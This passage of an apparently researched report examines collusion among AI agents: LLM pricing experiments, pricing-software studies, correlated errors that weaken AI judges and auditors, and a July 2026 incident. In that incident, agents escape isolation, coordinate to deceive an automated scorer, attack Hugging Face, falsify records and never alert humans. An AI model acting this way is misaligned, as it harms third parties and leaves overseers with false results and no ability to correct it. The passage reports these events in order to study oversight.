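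When one model charged slightly less than the other, it earned more. In a market with two Gemini agents and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and had a profit score of 59 per cent, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and scored 87 per cent. Fish and colleagues had found the same with two GPT-4 agents, where the one given the more collusive instruction charged more and earned less. Earning less than a rival by keeping prices up would give a firm a reason to switch to a less cooperative model, but a 200-round experiment cannot show whether firms would notice and switch.

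*Institutional AI* (2026) also compared models from different companies, using pairs of sellers that chose quantities. According to Lee's summary, pairs that combined two different models from among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash colluded about as much as pairs that used the same model. Both experiments therefore give little support to the idea that buying a second system from another company is enough to prevent collusion.

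All of these models are weaker than the best available by October 2026. Lee's are the cheapest of their generation, and even GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's leading model. Stronger models may be better at finding profitable prices, which could help them collude or discover sooner that undercutting is profitable.

### Agents that can talk, and agents under supervision

In the experiments described so far, sellers could communicate only through their prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) let each seller send one message per round to all the other sellers. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds in a double auction, where buyers announce what they would pay and sellers announce what they would accept. At the start, buyers offered $80 to $85 and sellers asked for $95 to $100.

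The agents used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Mixing the two models in a group of sellers did not always make collusion less likely than using only one, but regulatory oversight did reduce collusion. Fish and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which the models colluded by communicating in ways other than through prices.

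However, a high price in such an auction need not result from collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that double auctions among language models approach the competitive outcome less reliably than those among people. To measure collusion, experimenters therefore have to compare agents that can coordinate against a control group of similar agents that cannot, because even the control group may not reach the textbook competitive price.

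*Institutional AI* found that instructions forbidding its AI sellers to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement system did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that a similar instruction pushed prices almost down to cost. The two experiments used different markets and different wording, and Keppo and colleagues had only five runs of each kind, so it is unclear how reliably such instructions prevent collusion. External enforcement has the advantage of not depending on how an agent interprets its instructions.

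In the experiments by Fish, Keppo, Lee and their colleagues, agents could betray a rival only by undercutting it. They had no authority to report to and no reward for exposing anyone. The experiments therefore test the temptation to undercut, which weakens cartels, but not the temptation to expose a colleague for a reward, on which Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme of paired auditors depends. An experiment closer to Drexler's proposal would have two agents inspect the same work separately, let the owner of the work offer bribes to both, and vary the reward for exposing a colleague who lies.

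## Observations of released AI systems

Sellers were using software to set real prices years before researchers tested language models in laboratory markets. Economists can therefore compare sellers' earnings before and after they adopted the software, although they cannot choose who adopts it or when.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what then happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charged for fuel and what they paid for it.

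The researchers did not know when each station had adopted the software, so they looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a station's pricing pattern changes abruptly. For example, a station might start changing its price much more often. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method mostly identified real adopters.

A station might also have bought the software because its local market was already changing. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision at headquarters affects many stations, so it is less likely to reflect conditions at any one of them.

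Stations with no local competitor earned no more after adopting the software. Stations with competitors earned more, but only if all their local competitors had adopted it too. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins in markets with two stations did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. A station that had earned 8 cents a litre would then earn a little over 10.

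If the software only helped a station judge what drivers would pay, a station without competitors should have gained as well. The higher margins therefore seem to come from a change in how the stations competed. But two neighbouring stations could see each other's prices before the software existed, and with a critical discount factor of 0.5 they were almost certainly patient enough to collude. So the software probably did not make collusion newly possible. It may have helped the stations settle on a higher price, or made their response to a price cut faster and more certain. It may also have kept prices high without any threat of retaliation, as Q-learning sometimes does in the laboratory. Data on margins alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

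Two stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, discuss how a supplier could become a hub that coordinates the firms using its software. The rivals would then not need to contact one another, and we could learn little from the result about whether independently developed systems collude.

A similar concern about shared data applies to RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Department of Justice's case against the company targeted information-sharing as a way of making coordination possible. In their model, where sellers have unequal data, collusion is easier to sustain when sellers are more likely to notice undercutting. A shared recommendation could also give landlords a price to settle on without bargaining. Keppo and colleagues see their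 experiments as support for the theory behind the case, though in those experiments they took data away from one seller instead of pooling data from many.

Keppo and colleagues point out that language models have not been setting prices long enough to produce large-scale public data. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its US domestic fares.

### Different models, similar mistakes

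A developer who wants AI systems to check one another needs to know how different the available systems are. Researchers have measured this by comparing the mistakes models make on questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

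| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met would often choose the same one. But some of the similarities are hard to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

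*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), builds on a measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong. Very accurate models match on most questions by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

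Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would match on 82 per cent. If they actually match on 91 per cent, their error consistency is the excess over 82 per cent divided by the largest possible excess, 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer. A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

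Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers found that harder questions explained little of this trend, but they did not establish its cause. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on the leaderboards they studied.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will pass the wrong answer. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the small Qwen model was right less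 often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the Llama model).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models from different developers: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 cases and was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

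Choosing models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. On the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues studied, having the same developer raised a pair's rate of shared wrong answers by 7 and 2 percentage points when other features were equal. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports no such effect. Pairs of models with the same pre-training lineage exceeded the level expected from independent errors by 10.3 points, and other pairs exceeded it by 11.6. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

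A difference in ability mattered much more. When Hossain and colleagues paired leading models with small open ones, the average correlation between their errors was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

### What a second auditor is worth

Suppose that an AI auditor passes 8 per cent of false reports by mistake, and that a second auditor, equally good, checks the same reports. If m is the error rate of each and ρ the correlation between their errors, both miss a false report with probability

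m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two auditors each miss 8 per cent of false reports and their errors are independent, both would miss 0.64 per cent of false reports. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 4.8 per cent. Of every 800 false reports that the first auditor misses, the second would catch 736 if the errors are independent, but only 324 if they are correlated.

The table extends the example to a much weaker second auditor, with figures close to those of Hossain and colleagues' small models. It assumes that each auditor wrongly flags honest reports as often as it passes false ones, and that the principal investigates if either auditor flags a report.

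| Second auditor | Error rate | Correlation with the first | False reports missed, per 10,000 | Honest reports flagged, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 800 | 800 |
| Equally good, independent | 8% | 0 | 64 | 1,536 |
| Equally good, similar errors | 8% | 0.56 | 476 | 1,124 |
| Much weaker, different errors | 34% | 0.07 | 362 | 3,838 |

The weak auditor catches more of the first auditor's oversights than the strong auditor whose errors are similar to the first's. But it also raises so many false alarms that the principal would have to investigate more than a third of the honest reports. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an investigation costs and how much damage a false report can do.

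Hossain and colleagues express the same problem as an effective number of judges, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with an average correlation of ρ. By this formula, their three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to no more than 1.8. They warn that the figure describes how much independent evidence the judges provide and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

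Still, in two studies, larger panels did not meaningfully outperform their best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87 per cent of those models chose the same wrong answer.

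On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of those 15 models was right, but a principal who only counts votes cannot tell which one. Kofman and Lawarrée's principal can, because an honest auditor in their scheme has evidence that proves her case. A model that disagrees with the rest is therefore much more useful if someone can check its answer.

### Shared errors are not collusion

Two auditors who misread the same invoice are not colluding, because they have not coordinated or gained anything. The measurements above therefore show how much a second opinion is worth, but not whether the models would collude.

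Collusion and shared error also need different remedies. A reward for exposing a colleague's lie does nothing if the auditor believes the false report herself. Two auditors whose errors are completely independent could still both accept a bribe to hide the truth. Only an independent source of truth, like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, helps with both problems.

A principal that receives two identical false reports may not know whether the auditors colluded or made the same mistake independently. It could test them on cases where it already knows the answer and vary how much they gain by staying silent. If they miss the same cases regardless of the gain, a shared error is the more likely explanation. If they miss more cases when they gain more from silence, collusion is more likely, though each auditor may be responding to the incentive on its own.

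Similarity between AI models can make collusion easier, because similar models may predict one another better. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity could help models cooperate and also scheme together, but they did not test this.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account.

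About 5 per cent of the agents ran on a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit flaws in software, and it had turned off some of the safeguards that normally limit such work. Each agent had to use one particular flaw, but some tasks were impossible to complete that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found an improvised message board where others were doing the same.

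Between 8 and 13 July the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this concerned joint projects to deceive the automated scorer into passing work they had not done as instructed. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This was collusion in the sense used here, because the agents acted together for a shared benefit at the expense of Hugging Face and of OpenAI, which would have received false results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

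The agents had not achieved their main aim by 13 July, when the period METR studied ended. They soon worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not running. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained records that agents had falsified, apparently all in small tests. An auditor who relies on an agent's own records therefore has to make sure that the agent cannot alter them.

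An unusual weakness of METR's findings is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They had to use it because the transcripts were so long. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

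### A large group with nothing to divide

The size of the group did not prevent collusion. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. This figure covers only agents already on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which do not appear in METR's data.

The number of agents probably mattered so little because the agents, unlike the members of a cartel, had no fixed profit to divide. A method for deceiving the scorer could have worked for hundreds of agents at once, and one agent's pass took nothing from another. Having more agents also meant that more of them could share the work.

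The group's size made it harder to manage. Agents assigned tasks to one another and developed rules for claiming a job, pausing it or vetoing another agent's plan. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But some agents ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages so that others could verify who had sent them.

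The agents also began cooperating without a long relationship. On 6 July, before these tests started, OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents were using as a message board, which erased their messages. It restarted the experiments the next day, and by 8 July new agents were communicating again. Erasing the old messages therefore did not prevent collusion while the new agents could still find a way to communicate.

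### Agents that sacrificed their own chances

METR noticed no agents that let others do all the work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the group could learn from the result. Other agents recruited them for these experiments, sometimes with considerable pressure. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that it had no score left to lose, while the information could save hundreds of other agents.

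Many of these sacrifices were small. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left, and several volunteers thought they could no longer succeed at their own task. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run after noting that its own utility might already be near zero.

Agents with more to lose could be less willing to help the others. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment removed its own contribution minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its score to be greater than the benefit to the others. This resembles an auditor who gives her colleagues' payoffs some weight but still cares more about her own.

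METR also used software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. The classifications suggest that most agents joined because they expected to find something useful for cheating, whether or not they also cared about the group.

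The agents' shared origin may have helped them coordinate. METR observed that they often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. But both models came from OpenAI, and no group of agents from several developers faced the same situation, so we cannot tell whether more varied agents would have behaved differently.

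### Objections, but no reports

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR describes one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept attacking but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as deceptive, and the first obeyed.

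None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

These agents had no incentive to inform on one another, unlike cartel members who can apply for leniency or Kofman and Lawarrée's paired auditors. Reporting would not have raised their scores, and it could have ended the joint effort they hoped to benefit from. None of them reported the others, so developers cannot count on agents to do so unprompted, though agents might respond differently if they had a reward and an easy way to report. Some agents raised concerns, but only to the other agents. One found an exposed private key and posted an urgent call for containment on the message board.
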